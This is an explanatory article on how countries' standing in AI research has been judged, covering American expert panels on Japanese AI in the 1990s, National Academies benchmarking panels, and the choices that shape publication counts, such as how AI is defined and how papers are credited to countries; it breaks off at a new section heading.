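# Measuring a country's standing in AI research with expert panels and quantitative indicators

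## What national standing in AI research means and how it came to be measured

National standing in AI research is a country's position relative to other countries at one date. Governments want to know it because they pay for much of the research and worry about rivals catching up. They rely on the opinions of specialists who know the laboratories and on analysts' counts of things such as papers or researchers. An indicator is a countable quantity used as a sign of standing.

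A claim like "China leads in AI research" could refer to published papers, researchers, working models, or the money and computing power behind them, and the leader today depends on which is meant. China publishes the most AI papers, while American companies build the strongest models and control more computing power. Researchers can be counted for either country, since many of the best earned their first degree in China and now work in the United States.

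Two people can quote correct figures and still disagree about which country leads. It helps to ask whether a figure measures research inputs (money, staff, computers) or outputs (papers, models), because a country can be far ahead on inputs and still produce little.

Comparing countries' research is usually called "international benchmarking", a term that causes some confusion in AI. *Experiments in International Benchmarking of US Research Fields* (2000), a study by the National Academies, the main scientific advisory bodies of the United States, uses it to mean comparing the quality and impact of one country's research with the best in the world. AI researchers use "benchmark" to mean a standard set of tasks on which they score models. "Model test" is a less ambiguous name for that. A model test ranks models, and it compares countries only when someone assigns each model to the country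 of the company that built it. The scores can then serve as one indicator among others in an international comparison, but they don't measure, for example, whether a country is training enough young researchers.

### American panels on Japanese AI

Americans were sending experts to Japan to judge its AI research more than thirty years ago. In 1982 the Japanese government launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year plan to build machines that would draw logical inferences on many processors at once. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) put the investment at ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. American firms were losing ground in high-technology markets in the 1980s, and officials in Washington wanted to know how good Japanese research was.

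The Japanese Technology Evaluation Center (JTEC) existed to report on Japanese technology. Loyola College in Maryland ran it, and the National Science Foundation was its main funder. Paul Herer of the foundation explained the reasoning in his foreword to Carbonell, Rich and colleagues (1992), *JTEC Panel Report on Machine Translation In Japan*. He wrote that most public studies of foreign research were "input" studies, which measured spending, personnel and facilities but not how much good work resulted. Judging the results was harder, he explained, because it required subjective analysis by experts in the field, which is still the basic reason for using a panel.

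The procedure was much the same for each technology. Government agencies willing to share the cost chose the topic. The foundation then picked about six American experts from universities, industry and government, who each worked for roughly a month, spread over a year. They read the literature, toured Japanese laboratories together for at least a week, and presented their findings at a one-day workshop where invited participants could criticise the findings. The panels also sent drafts to their Japanese hosts for comment. The final reports were public, and Herer noted that the Japanese used them as independent proof of the quality of their research.

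The machine translation panel, under Jaime Carbonell, visited 25 sites in six days in November 1990, and individual members visited three more. The panelists brought their own texts and asked their hosts to interrupt the prepared demonstrations to translate them. The hosts agreed, which gave the panel better evidence than the demonstrations alone.

Carbonell then compared the two countries on twelve dimensions, drawing a line for each country from the present to the mid-to-late 1990s. He described these charts as rough composite estimates from what the panel knew. No formula stood behind them. Eight of the twelve show the pattern:

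| Dimension | Ahead at the time | Expectation for the mid-to-late 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Funding for machine translation research | Japan | US funding rises gradually |
| Commercial use | Japan | Japan grows, the US hardly moves |
| Acceptance by users | Japan | Japan keeps its lead |
| Accuracy | Neither | Both improve steadily |
| Shared dictionaries and knowledge bases | Japan | The gap may narrow |
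| Funding for basic research on language processing | US, traditionally | Japan overtakes, if it has not already |
| Variety of languages | US | The gap narrows |
| Variety of technical approaches | US | US keeps its lead |

The comparison produced no overall leader, and Carbonell did not name one. Japan was ahead on products, but there was some reason to expect the next new ideas to come from the United States.

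In hindsight, the last row mattered most. Carbonell credited the United States with a variety of approaches, "for better or worse". One of them was IBM's statistical method, which learned to translate from large collections of paired sentences. Carbonell and colleagues gave it one line, next to two Japanese methods that also relied on paired sentences, and called all three early but promising. They saw the field moving instead toward deeper hand-built analysis of meaning. Learning from paired text later took over machine translation, first with statistics and then with neural networks, and large hand-built dictionaries lost much of their value. The panel may well have been right about who was ahead on every row, but it could not know how much each row would matter ten or twenty years later.

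### The panel on knowledge-based systems

The better-known JTEC study of AI dealt with knowledge-based systems, also called expert systems, which store a specialist's knowledge, mostly as if-then rules, and apply it to tasks such as diagnosis or scheduling. They were AI's main commercial success at the time. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist and a pioneer of the technique, chaired the panel. *Knowledge-based systems in Japan* (Feigenbaum, Engelmore and colleagues, 1994) reports that the panel visited 19 Japanese sites in March 1992, drew on other contacts before and after the trip, and published its final report in May 1993. The National Science Foundation and the Pentagon's research agency, known as ARPA or DARPA in different years, paid for the study.

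Feigenbaum summarised the verdict at a scientific meeting the following February, and the account in the Stanford University News Service's *Japan's use of artificial intelligence equals U.S.* breaks it into separate judgements:

- In basic research, the United States kept its lead in both quality and quantity.
- In applied research and development, the two countries did about the same amount of work, and the Japanese work was better.
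- In applications, Japan had reached parity, and its number of systems was growing faster.
- Japan led in connecting expert systems to other software, in using them in consumer products, and in supporting the people who built new ones.

The news office's headline mentioned only the parity in applications, which the panel had measured relative to each country's gross domestic product. Absolute size gave a different picture. The US Department of Commerce's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* estimated the world market for AI systems in 1993 at about $900 million and the North American part at roughly $600 million. These estimates are not fully comparable with the panel's findings, because the department counted all AI systems and the panel only expert systems. Still, adjusting for gross domestic product did much to make Japan look equal.

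Some of the panel's evidence was also weaker than it sounds. Feigenbaum's favourite example was Sekisui Heim, a maker of modular houses that had invested about $3.5 million in expert systems and, by its own estimate, was saving about $8 million a year. This illustrates his point that Japanese firms adopted the technology without much fuss, but one enthusiastic company's experience can't establish how Japan compares with other countries.

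The Commerce Department instead sent a questionnaire to American companies and universities, asking them to place the United States on a five-step scale. Twenty of 34 companies and 16 of 22 universities thought the American lead was eroding and that the country was already behind in at least some areas. Only three companies and two universities considered the United States simply in the lead. These results broadly agree with those of Feigenbaum's panel, but the two are not quite independent because the respondents belonged to the same small community and many depended on federal research money, which was shrinking. In the same survey, respondents urged the government to maintain its funding.

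### Judging the Fifth Generation project

The Fifth Generation project was the reason many Americans feared Japanese AI. Feigenbaum and Shrobe (1993), in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project*, gave it a mixed evaluation in the year the panel reported. Shrobe had been a member of the panel. By Feigenbaum's account, the project reached its planned speed of about 150 million logical inferences per second and produced an excellent system for logic programming on parallel machines. (A logic program is a set of facts and rules from which the computer draws conclusions.) But the applications never went beyond demonstrations. The researchers had also committed to Prolog, a programming language outside the mainstream, and the Japanese computer manufacturers that supplied the staff lost interest.

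In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, the German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel (1992) recognized that the project's success depended on how it was judged. He wrote that an economist would have to call it a total failure, because its economic impact was probably close to zero. He thought this test was senseless for basic research, whose effects take many years to arrive, so he judged the project as a scientist. He also expected that its long-run impact would probably be enormous. The impact turned out to be smaller than that, although the project did advance the study of programs that run many logical steps at once.

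Bibel's problem is harder for a national assessment, which has to apply the same measure to every country. In 1992, the Fifth Generation project made Japan look strong if judged by engineering targets but weak if judged by products in use. Yet ordinary Japanese companies were doing well at the time with expert systems that owed little to the project.

### How the verdict looks now

In 2019 several pioneers of expert systems met to discuss what had happened to their industry. Feigenbaum says in the transcript (Computer History Museum, 2020) that rule-based programs are still part of ordinary business software. He recalls that Oracle employees at one of his tutorials in the mid-1980s said they could build the technique directly into their own product. The moderator concluded, without objection from anyone in the room, that expert systems had spread everywhere but had failed as a separate industry.

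This supports one part of the panel's verdict. The panel had singled out integration with other software as a Japanese strength, and the technology survived through such integration. Feigenbaum's memories also fit what he reported about American reluctance. He recalls trying to sell expert-system tools to Shell and meeting an information systems manager who thought he was crazy.

The verdict proved a poor guide to national standing in AI as a whole, because the field moved to machine learning and neural networks, where Japan's lead in applying expert systems gave it little advantage. The *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* forecast at the time that neural networks, "long neglected", would grow fast and might overtake knowledge-based systems. Feigenbaum's panel did the narrower job it was assigned, and it would be a mistake to read its findings as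 a ranking of countries in AI. Another JTEC panel, on databases, warned readers in 1992 against extending its conclusions even to other areas of computer science.

A panel's sponsors and members may also have an interest in its findings. Feigenbaum told the 2019 meeting that DARPA officials had used the Fifth Generation project as an "excuse" to get more money from the Pentagon and Congress, partly to continue an AI programme that dated from the 1960s. He denied that the fading of the Japanese threat had ended the funding. DARPA was a sponsor of his panel, and he had tried to sell expert systems commercially. This does not prove that the panel exaggerated Japanese strength, and his evaluation of the Fifth Generation project was hardly flattering. But an agency that gains from having a strong rival has a conflict of interest when it sponsors a study of that rival's strength, and the same problem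 applies to assessments of China today.

### The goals and the law of 1993

The JTEC panels answered questions about one technology and, usually, one rival. In 1993 the National Academies' Committee on Science, Engineering, and Public Policy proposed two broader goals for the United States. It should be among the world leaders in all major fields of science, and it should hold a clear lead in some of them. A country can meet the first goal while trailing somebody in every field, as long as it stays close enough to the front to understand a breakthrough made elsewhere and build on it. The second goal requires choosing the fields in which the country needs to lead. Finding out whether a country meets either goal requires comparing it with the rest of the world, field by field.

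The Government Performance and Results Act, which Congress passed in the same year, gave agencies a more immediate reason to care. It requires every federal agency, including those that fund research, to report on its performance annually. This is much harder for an agency that funds mathematics than for one that processes applications, because a year's spending on mathematics may show no result for a decade. The National Academies linked the growing need for objective evaluation to this law and noted that a 1995 report on federal research spending had already recommended international benchmarking as a source of evidence for Congress and the executive branch.

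The committee acknowledged that the idea was not new, but believed nobody had tried it on a scale large enough to inform national policy. It chose expert panels but found few earlier examples to follow, so it tested the method on three fields outside AI before publishing its conclusions in 2000.

Later assessors added a great deal of counting to the panels' opinions. In AI a full assessment now goes roughly in this order, though the middle steps often run side by side:

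1. Set the scope: which research, which countries, and what kind of lead.
2. Convene the experts.
3. Turn their judgements into scores, or into estimates of how many years one country is behind another.
4. Count papers, citations and patents.
5. Count researchers and find out where they work.
6. Compare the models each country produces and the resources behind them.
7. Combine the evidence into a judgement.
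8. Decide when to do it again.

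## Setting the scope: which research, which countries, which kind of lead

Before counting anything, an assessor has to decide which papers are AI papers, which country gets the credit for each, and whether leading means having better papers on average or having the best ones. These decisions can shift the year in which one country overtakes another, and a few of them change which country leads.

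### Deciding what counts as AI

The easiest way to identify AI research is to search titles and abstracts for keywords, but the result depends heavily on which keywords are used. Lu, Tang and Zhou (2023), in *An Ensemble Approach for Research Article Identification*, searched Web of Science, a commercial index of research, for work published from 2013 to 2022. The phrase "artificial intelligence" alone returned 95,835 items. A longer list from an earlier study, with terms like "machine learning" and "deep learning", returned 662,844, even though they ran it on only part of the index.

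Longer lists also pull in papers that merely use AI. *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023) describes a check of 100 papers that matched a list of AI phrases. Fourteen belonged to core AI fields, 69 applied AI to some other subject, and 17 appeared to be false matches. Whether to count the 69 depends on the purpose. A government should include them if it wants to know how far AI has spread through its science, but they mostly obscure who is likely to invent the next method.

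There are several alternatives to keywords:

- **Subject categories.** Some databases sort papers into fields automatically. The OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, counts a paper as AI if OpenAlex, a free index of research, tags it "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". A computer vision paper without either tag doesn't count.
- **Lists of top venues.** Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, took 106,622 full-length papers from 13 leading conferences. Reviewers have already judged these papers, which keeps out most of the junk. But the list has no robotics conference, so a country that is strong in robotics would get little credit for it.
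- **Trained classifiers.** On arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before formal publication, authors tag their papers by subject and editors check the tags. A program can learn from these examples what an AI abstract looks like and then label papers from elsewhere.
- **Language models.** The prompts in *When AI Meets Science* (2026) tell a model to copy out the sentences about methods in an abstract and then ask whether any of them mention AI. This finds uses of AI, so it gives a broad definition.

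*Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) compares four methods of finding AI papers in the same 72.6 million publications. One method groups papers that cite each other and counts a whole group as AI if most of its papers appear to be about AI. The study comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

| Method | Papers labelled AI | With a US affiliation | With a Chinese affiliation | Share of top AI conference papers found |
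|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 2.5 million | 13% | 44% | 50% |
| Subject categories | 2.7 million | 13% | 41% | 44% |
| Classifier trained on arXiv | 2.7 million | 14% | 38% | 81% |
| Citation groups | 1.7 million | 13% | 35% | 76% |

The American share hardly changes, while China's varies by nine percentage points. Language probably explains part of this, because the keyword list included 35 Chinese terms but the classifier can process only English.

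The 81% figure somewhat overstates the classifier's performance, because its training data included many of the same conference papers. But one of its "misses" was a web conference paper on the online black market Silk Road, which few people would call AI research. The classifier still looks like the best choice for English papers, and Schoeberl and colleagues recommend adding a keyword search for Chinese ones.

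Defining the field by a list of top venues would have put the United States ahead of China. At the leading AI conferences since 2010, 45% of papers had an American affiliation and 25% a Chinese one, whereas under all four methods in the table China's share is more than twice the American share. A venue list selects for quality as well as defining the field, and readers may not notice the selection.

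### When did China pass the United States?

In an earlier CSET study, *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*, Murdick, Dunham and Melot (2020) studied this problem using a question policymakers were asking, namely when China's output of leading papers overtook that of the United States and the European Union. They merged three databases, kept the English-language articles from 2010 to 2019, and labelled the AI papers with a classifier trained on arXiv data. They then calculated each region's share of the most-cited 1% of papers for each year.

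| Research area | China passes the EU | China passes the US |
|---|---|---|
| All AI | 2015 | 2018 |
| Computer vision | 2014 | 2017 |
| Robotics | 2017 | 2019 |
| Natural language processing | 2019 | Not by 2019 |

Anyone who read only the top row would have concluded that China had overtaken the United States and missed the American lead in language processing, the subfield that produced large language models. Carbonell's panel on machine translation had a similar problem thirty years earlier, when nobody could tell which row of its comparison would matter most.

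The study also compared three definitions of AI: the classifier, a keyword search, and a hybrid method from the publisher Elsevier. Only 19% of the articles that met at least one definition met all three. Among the most-cited 1%, the share rose to 32%.

The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, had projected that China would pass the United States in 2025, seven years later than CSET's date. Murdick and colleagues list several causes of the difference besides the definition of AI. The institute used a single database, while CSET combined three. The two teams' methods for finding an author's country gave different results for 10% of articles, and CSET kept every paper that tied for a place in the top 1%. The institute's date was also a forecast, whereas CSET's came from a count. In CSET's own data, changing only the database moved the dates when China passed the United States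 by one to three years.

### Choosing the subfields

The National Academies proposed defining a field as the related areas that researchers can move between without leaving their expertise. They accepted that the choice of subfields would still be somewhat subjective and might differ between assessments.

By this rule, language and vision were separate fields twenty years ago and are now nearly one. Li and colleagues mapped conference papers by the similarity of their texts. The subfields had clear borders in 2000–2009, but by 2020–2024 the language and vision regions had merged, which they attribute to models that handle both text and images. The same panel of experts could probably now judge both.

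Their evidence on whether researchers actually move between topics is less clear. They compared the mix of topics that the 3,000 most productive authors in each subfield worked on from one period to the next, on a scale where zero means no change. The medians were between 0.25 and 0.30, which they read as fairly stable. However, prolific authors have little reason to switch topics, and the rule is about whether researchers could switch.

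Robotics is easier to separate. It uses learning methods from the rest of AI but also requires knowledge of motors, sensors and control, so an expert on language models would struggle to judge it.

AI safety research fits the rule badly. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) tags safety papers automatically. According to ETO's *Documentation*, its definition of safety research covers robustness, unwanted bias, explainability and value alignment, among other things. Someone who studies bias in lending software can't easily switch to the alignment of language models, while someone who studies the inner workings of language models could easily move into ordinary language-model research. A government may still want a separate figure for safety, but it should expect a rough one. When two people independently labelled 256 articles, they agreed on 75% of them. About 73% of the papers that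 the resulting classifier marked as safety research met the annotators' standard, and it found about 80% of all the papers that did.

Counting small subfields separately makes sense even if one panel judges several of them, because the counts are easy to add up later (as long as nobody counts a paper twice), while a single total for "AI" is very hard to split.

### Assigning work to countries

The usual rule assigns a paper to the countries where its authors' employers are. An assessor could instead go by where the employers are headquartered, or by where the authors were born or trained. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) gives the example of a paper with four authors at American institutions, one at a Chinese institution and one at a French one.

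Suppose the author in China works at the Beijing laboratory of an American company, and the other five work for local employers. Three of the six authors were born in China, and one each in the United States, India and France. Three earned their first degrees in the United States, two in China and one in France.

The credit also depends on how the assessor treats joint papers. Hung divides one credit among the authors. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), gives each country on the paper a full credit. Murdick and colleagues excluded papers shared by two or more of their three regions.

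| Rule | US | China | France | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's location | 4/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Employer's headquarters | 5/6 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Birthplace | 1/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| First degree | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Employer's location, whole credits (Stanford HAI) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Employer's location, shared papers left out (Murdick and colleagues) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Assigning research to countries by the employer's location is the best way to measure what research a country can do at home. The location of the headquarters matters more for determining who controls the results. Where researchers trained gives some information about a country's universities, and surveys of researchers often use it. Birthplace is a poor guide to research strength.

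Classifying research by location and by headquarters gives the most different results for multinational laboratories. The Swin Transformer paper, one of the five most-cited vision papers in Li and colleagues' data, has a first author from Microsoft Research Asia, so it is Chinese by location and American by headquarters. Stanford HAI uses both approaches in one chapter. It assigns AI models to countries by the location of the authors' institutions, but when it ranks organizations, it counts the work of DeepMind, a London laboratory, under its American owner, Google.

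Researchers with two affiliations complicate the count even when the assessor divides the credit. If the Beijing author in the example also had a post at an American university, the assessor could split that sixth equally between the two countries or give all of it to one. Hung warns that the outcome depends on how OpenAlex records the affiliations, which may vary from paper to paper.

Counting Hong Kong as part of China could change which country leads. Hong Kong, Taiwan and Macau have their own country codes in OpenAlex, so "China" in many studies means only the mainland. Stanford HAI credits 46 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 to the United States, 41 to China and 15 to Hong Kong. Adding 41 and 15 would probably count some papers twice, because they have authors in both Hong Kong and the mainland. But if at least six of Hong Kong's 15 have no mainland author, China and Hong Kong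 together have more of these papers than the United States.

Treating the European Union as a bloc has a similar effect. Hung puts its share of AI papers in 2025 at 12.4%, slightly above the United States' 12.0%, while Germany alone has 2.8%. He excludes Britain (2.7%) from the bloc in all years, even those when it was a member, so that Brexit doesn't cause a sudden change in the trend.

Many papers have no known country, which can distort the shares more than any of these rules. For 2024, Stanford HAI gives China 17.8% of AI papers and Hung gives it 33.1%, although both use OpenAlex. Stanford HAI includes papers of unknown origin in the total, where they make up 39%, while Hung excludes them. Excluding them would raise Stanford HAI's figure for China to about 29%. Either method can misstate a country's share if the papers of unknown origin come disproportionately from certain countries.

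### Average, top tier or single best

The same AI Index report can support opposite claims about which country is ahead. In 2024 China published 17.8% of AI papers, more than twice the United States' 7.3%. But Chinese papers received 20.6% of citations and American papers 12.6%, so the average American paper was cited about one and a half times as often as the average Chinese one.

Which country leads in top-tier research depends on where the tier begins. Hung finds that China recently had the largest share of "high-impact" papers, which in his data means roughly the top quarter by citations. The United States is still slightly ahead in the top 100, which is about one paper in 2,600. Murdick and colleagues also noticed that a less demanding threshold generally raised China's share. An assessor who chooses the threshold after seeing the data can therefore more or less choose which country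 leads.

A country's single best result is the least stable measure of its standing. According to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026, and the two countries had swapped places several times since early 2025. Such a result may depend on one company and when it last released a model. It matters most when the question is what a country's most capable system can do.

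A country's top tier of research is usually the fairest test of the National Academies' goal of being among the world leaders in every major field. An average falls when a country adds many ordinary papers, even if its best work is as good as before.

### What an assessment should state about its scope

- How it defines AI, including the search terms or training examples, and how many known AI papers the method finds.
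- Which databases, languages and years it covers, and when the assessors downloaded the data.
- Which subfields it uses, with a result for each.
- Which rule assigns work to countries, and what "China" and "Europe" include.
- How it treats joint papers, double affiliations, multinational laboratories and papers of unknown origin.
- Whether it compares totals, averages, a top tier or single best results, and whether the assessors fixed any threshold in advance.
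- How much the main finding changes under another reasonable choice on each of these points.

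## Convening an expert panel

An assessor needs experts to judge which results matter and which laboratories people in the field are watching, because counts don't show either. But experts' ties to colleagues, employers and home countries can influence their judgment, so the choice of panel members affects what the panel concludes.

The most carefully documented panels are the three on mathematics, materials science and immunology that the National Academies started in late 1996. Each had to judge where American research stood, what explained its position, and where it was heading. The panels were to offer findings but no recommendations, which made it harder to turn an assessment into a budget request.

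### The procedure

The details varied by field, but the steps were much the same:

1. A small oversight group picks the panel. Each group had about six people, two of them from the committee that ran the experiments and the rest from related boards.
2. The panel assembles. It had 12 members in mathematics, 13 in materials science and 14 in immunology. About half were American academics in the field, and the others came from industry, neighbouring fields and other countries. One member of the mathematics panel was a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who used mathematics in his research.
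3. The panel divides the field into subfields. The mathematicians started from the sections of their own international congresses and the materials scientists from a recent government report. The immunologists found no existing list, so they drew up four subfields and 21 narrower topics.
4. Panel members ask leading researchers whom they would invite to an imaginary conference, and count the countries of the people named.
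5. The panel compares the result with other evidence, such as citations, prizes and the speakers at real congresses.
6. The panel judges the country's present position and likely future in each subfield.
7. The panel writes its report, and outside reviewers criticise the draft before publication.

Each experiment took six to eight months and cost $50,000, according to the National Academies. The cost was low partly because the panelists worked unpaid. Organizers of an AI panel would have to ask some of the best-paid researchers in the world to do the same.

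### The virtual congress

The imaginary conference in step 4 is called a virtual congress. In immunology, panel members picked 5 to 15 respected researchers for each topic and reached them in person, by telephone or by mail. They asked each to imagine organizing a session on the topic and to list 5 to 20 speakers from anywhere in the world. The panel then counted how many of the speakers ran laboratories in the United States.

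Leading researchers already choose speakers this way for real conferences, and they often know who had an idea first. A panel can also produce results within weeks, while citations take years to build up. Arden Bement, who chaired the materials panel, told a workshop in 1999 that he had started as a skeptic but came to think one could get "80% of the value in 20% of the time".

The samples were small, though, with between three and 17 people answering for each topic. On apoptosis (the way cells kill themselves), four respondents named 28 speakers, 22 of them in the United States, and one more respondent could have changed that result considerably. The National Academies acknowledged that the samples for single topics were too small for statistical tests. The panel relied mainly on the four large subfields and put the American share at 60–70% in each.

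Two of the single topics had some of the larger samples. For lymphocyte development, 17 respondents gave 189 names, 98 of them American. For how the body tells its own cells from foreign ones, 11 respondents gave 122 names, 59 of them American. The United States thus had only about half of the top people named in two central topics of a field it was supposed to dominate.

The materials panel asked a slightly different question. Its members asked colleagues for five or six "hot topics" in each of nine subfields, and for the eight to 10 best people in each topic. The panel used the answers to score the United States on two scales:

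| Score | Position now | Likely future position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At the forefront | Gaining or extending its lead |
| 3 | Among the world leaders | Maintaining its position |
| 5 | Behind the world leaders | Losing ground |

Scores of 2 and 4 fell in between. Two scales are helpful because a country can be ahead while its lead is shrinking. For example, the panel thought the United States led in electronic and photonic materials, but that its lead was in danger because companies had cut back exploratory research.

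The scores describe only the United States, however. A reader can't learn from a 3 which other countries are among the leaders, or from a 5 how far behind the United States is. The panel also gave no formula for turning a list of names into a score, so another panel could have scored the same list differently. Later surveys, which ask many experts to score several countries, deal with some of these problems.

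### What the panels found

| Field | American position | Weaker areas | Main worries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | World leader | Some subfields | Dependence on recent immigrants; fewer American graduate students |
| Materials science | Among the leaders in every subfield and first in some; no country led overall | Making and processing materials | Ageing research facilities |
| Immunology | World leader, including in all four subfields | Several topics where the American share was near half | Too few patients for clinical trials; the rising cost of keeping laboratory mice |

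The panels' worries may have been more useful than their rankings. It was already well known that the United States was strong in mathematics, but Peter Lax, who chaired the mathematics panel, said he had been surprised by how much this strength depended on people from abroad. The panels based most of their explanations on their own judgement, because they found no numbers that could account for a country's performance.

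### Checking the names against other evidence

The immunologists did the most checking. They bought a database of highly cited papers and listed the 174 authors with more than five papers among each year's 200 most cited. They also went through three years of contents pages from five journals and noted where the head of each laboratory worked. They concluded that all three methods gave the United States a lead of two or three to one over the rest of the world combined.

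The methods agree, but most of the panel's data imply a smaller American lead than the one it reported. Adding up the names in the virtual congress puts about 62% of them in American laboratories. At least one row of the table looks misprinted, but it is too small to matter. The American share was also 62% for papers in the five journals, and 63% for high-impact papers. These shares amount to a lead of about 1.6 or 1.7 to one. Only the count of highly cited authors, at 72%, clearly supports the panel's figure. The journal count would also support it if *Blood* were excluded, since that journal published 40% of the papers and had more foreign authors than American ones.

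Agreement was also weaker on individuals than on countries, with only 54% of the highly cited authors appearing on any virtual congress list. The panel mostly blamed the database, which left out important journals such as *Cell*. That could have let weaker papers into the top 200, but a poll with few respondents per topic would also miss many good researchers. National shares, which are what matter here, seem more reliable than the lists of names behind them, so nobody should use a virtual congress to rank individuals.

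The three methods weren't fully independent, since well-known researchers attract both citations and invitations, and the panel said it couldn't tell how independent they were. In the panel's conclusions, the National Academies concede that a scientifically rigorous process "was not possible" for lack of unbiased data. The parent committee, however, called all three reports reasonably objective.

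Prizes and invited lectures are easy to count but hard to interpret. The panels assigned prizewinners to the country where they worked at the time of the assessment, which favours countries that attract people after they have become famous. The National Science Foundation's *Report of the Senior Assessment Panel* (1998), on mathematics, shows that of 16 mathematicians who won the Fields Medal between 1970 and 1990, eight lived in the United States when they won and 11 lived there by 1998. Four of the eight winners in the 1990s lived in the United States, but only one was born there. In immunology, 12 of the 16 Nobel laureates on the panel's list were not American citizens. An assessor should count winners by where they did the work to learn where discoveries happen, and by where they work now to learn who could make the next one.

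Lecture counts vary widely from one congress to the next because the numbers are small. Americans gave 50% of the one-hour lectures at the 1994 International Congress of Mathematicians and were due to give 38% in 1998, when Europeans had 48%. American mathematics can hardly have declined that much in four years, and Americans had 48% of the 45-minute lectures in 1998, compared with 36% for Europeans. Organizers also try to invite speakers from many countries, so the counts partly reflect their sense of fairness.

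### A second panel on mathematics

The best way to test a panel's findings is to ask a second panel the same question. This happened in mathematics when the National Science Foundation convened its own panel in March 1997. William Odom, a retired general, chaired it. Most of its members were leading mathematicians from outside the United States, and the others used mathematics in industry, finance or another science. None had recent funding from the foundation for mathematical research. They held their last meeting in September 1997, a month before the first panel's report came out.

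Odom's panel also concluded that the United States led the world but that its lead was fragile, because it depended heavily on immigrants, especially from the former communist countries. It found that foreign contributions outweighed American ones in a few subfields, including mathematical logic and ordinary differential equations. Crowley (1998), in *NSF Panel Calls for Stronger Linkages Between Creators and Users of Mathematics*, noted the similarity to the earlier panel's report when Odom's came out. The main difference was that Odom's panel made strong recommendations.

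The two panels' agreement is good evidence that the result didn't depend on a few personalities. But the second panel drew on an unpublished study that the committee behind the first panel had done of where mathematics professors had trained. The foundation's mathematics division supplied the second panel's staff and data, even though the panel was assessing the division's work. The question was also fairly easy, since hardly anyone doubted that the United States was ahead. Two panels could agree about that and still disagree about a close race, which is what many people want a panel to judge in AI.

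Odom asked in his preface how objective a report could be when the panel demanded more money for mathematics. He answered that most of the members were foreigners who could never claim the money. This addresses direct self-interest but not the belief, common among mathematicians everywhere, that governments should spend more on mathematics.

### Home bias

Home bias is the tendency of experts to name people from their own country. The immunologists noticed it in their first lists, where respondents in the United States routinely named a higher share of Americans than respondents elsewhere did. The answers also seemed to depend on who asked, since the panel's three foreign members often collected more foreign names than their American colleagues did. They may have called different people, or the same people may answer a French colleague differently from an American one. The panel didn't distinguish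 between these explanations.

The panel responded by polling more researchers abroad, aiming for equal numbers from the United States and elsewhere. In the final table, however, 89 of the 152 responses, or 59%, came from people in the United States. The panel also admitted that it had sampled the other countries unevenly.

The size of the bias is unknown because the table doesn't separate the names given by Americans from those given by others. According to the National Academies, the second round brought the results closer to the citation and journal counts. But a speaker at the 1999 workshop recalled that the quick first round had produced virtually the same result as the final one. Both accounts may be true, because a moderate bias changes the percentages without changing the conclusion when one country is far ahead. In a close race, it could decide which country comes first.

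The committee drew up rules for future panels from this experience:

- At least a third of the members should be researchers from outside the United States.
- Another third should come from industry and from related fields that use the research.
- American academics should make up no more than half.
- The oversight group that picks the panel should have foreign members too.

On a panel of 12, this means at least four foreign members and about four people from industry and related fields, which leaves four places for American academics in the field itself. None of the three original panels would have met this standard, because each had only three foreign members, at most a quarter of the panel. Two of the three on the immunology panel had moved to the United States by the time of the workshop. Several people at the workshop thought half of each panel should be foreign.

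The rules suit a comparison between the United States and the rest of the world, but in AI the comparison is often between the United States and China. Four Europeans would satisfy the first rule even if nobody on the panel had first-hand knowledge of a Chinese laboratory. A better rule would require some members from each country being compared and a good number from other countries.

### A worked example from robot learning

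Suppose a panel wants to compare countries in robot learning, the study of how robots can learn skills from data. It polls 20 leading researchers, and each names ten speakers. Twelve of the respondents work in the United States, four in China and four elsewhere. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Respondents | Names given | In the US | In China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 in the US | 120 | 78 (65%) | 18 (15%) | 24 (20%) |
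| 4 in China | 40 | 14 (35%) | 20 (50%) | 6 (15%) |
| 4 elsewhere | 40 | 18 (45%) | 10 (25%) | 12 (30%) |
| Raw count | 200 | 110 (55%) | 48 (24%) | 42 (21%) |
| Reweighted | – | 48% | 30% | 22% |

In the raw count, the United States leads China by 2.3 to one. But Americans gave 60% of the names, so their home bias has more weight than any other group's. The last row gives each group of respondents the same weight by averaging the three percentages in each column. For the United States this is (65 + 35 + 45) / 3, or about 48%, and its lead over China falls to 1.6 to one.

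Equal weights aren't neutral either. The respondents in China now account for a third of the result, and in this example they favour their own country somewhat more than the respondents in the United States favour theirs. The four respondents based in neither country put the United States ahead by 1.8 to one. Their view is probably the fairest, but it comes from only four people. If one of them had named eight Americans instead of four, the American share in that row would have risen from 45% to 55%.

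The United States leads under every method, but the panel can't say exactly by how much. It should report the range, from 1.6 to 2.3, and poll more people in third countries if it needs a narrower one. If the methods had disagreed about which country was ahead, the panel should have reported that the countries were too close to rank.

Some of the difference between the groups may also come from what they have read. Researchers in China may know of good work in Chinese laboratories that Americans haven't read. The panel could check this by sending experts in third countries the names that only one side gave, along with two or three of each person's recent papers.

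It should count people as well as mentions. The 110 American mentions could refer to 11 stars, each named by ten respondents, or to 60 different researchers. In the first case, a couple of resignations could noticeably weaken the country's position. The original panels faced a similar question about the rest of the world. A workshop participant pointed out that if half of a field's leaders are American, it matters whether the other half are nearly all in one country or spread over ten.

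### A later panel on advanced computing

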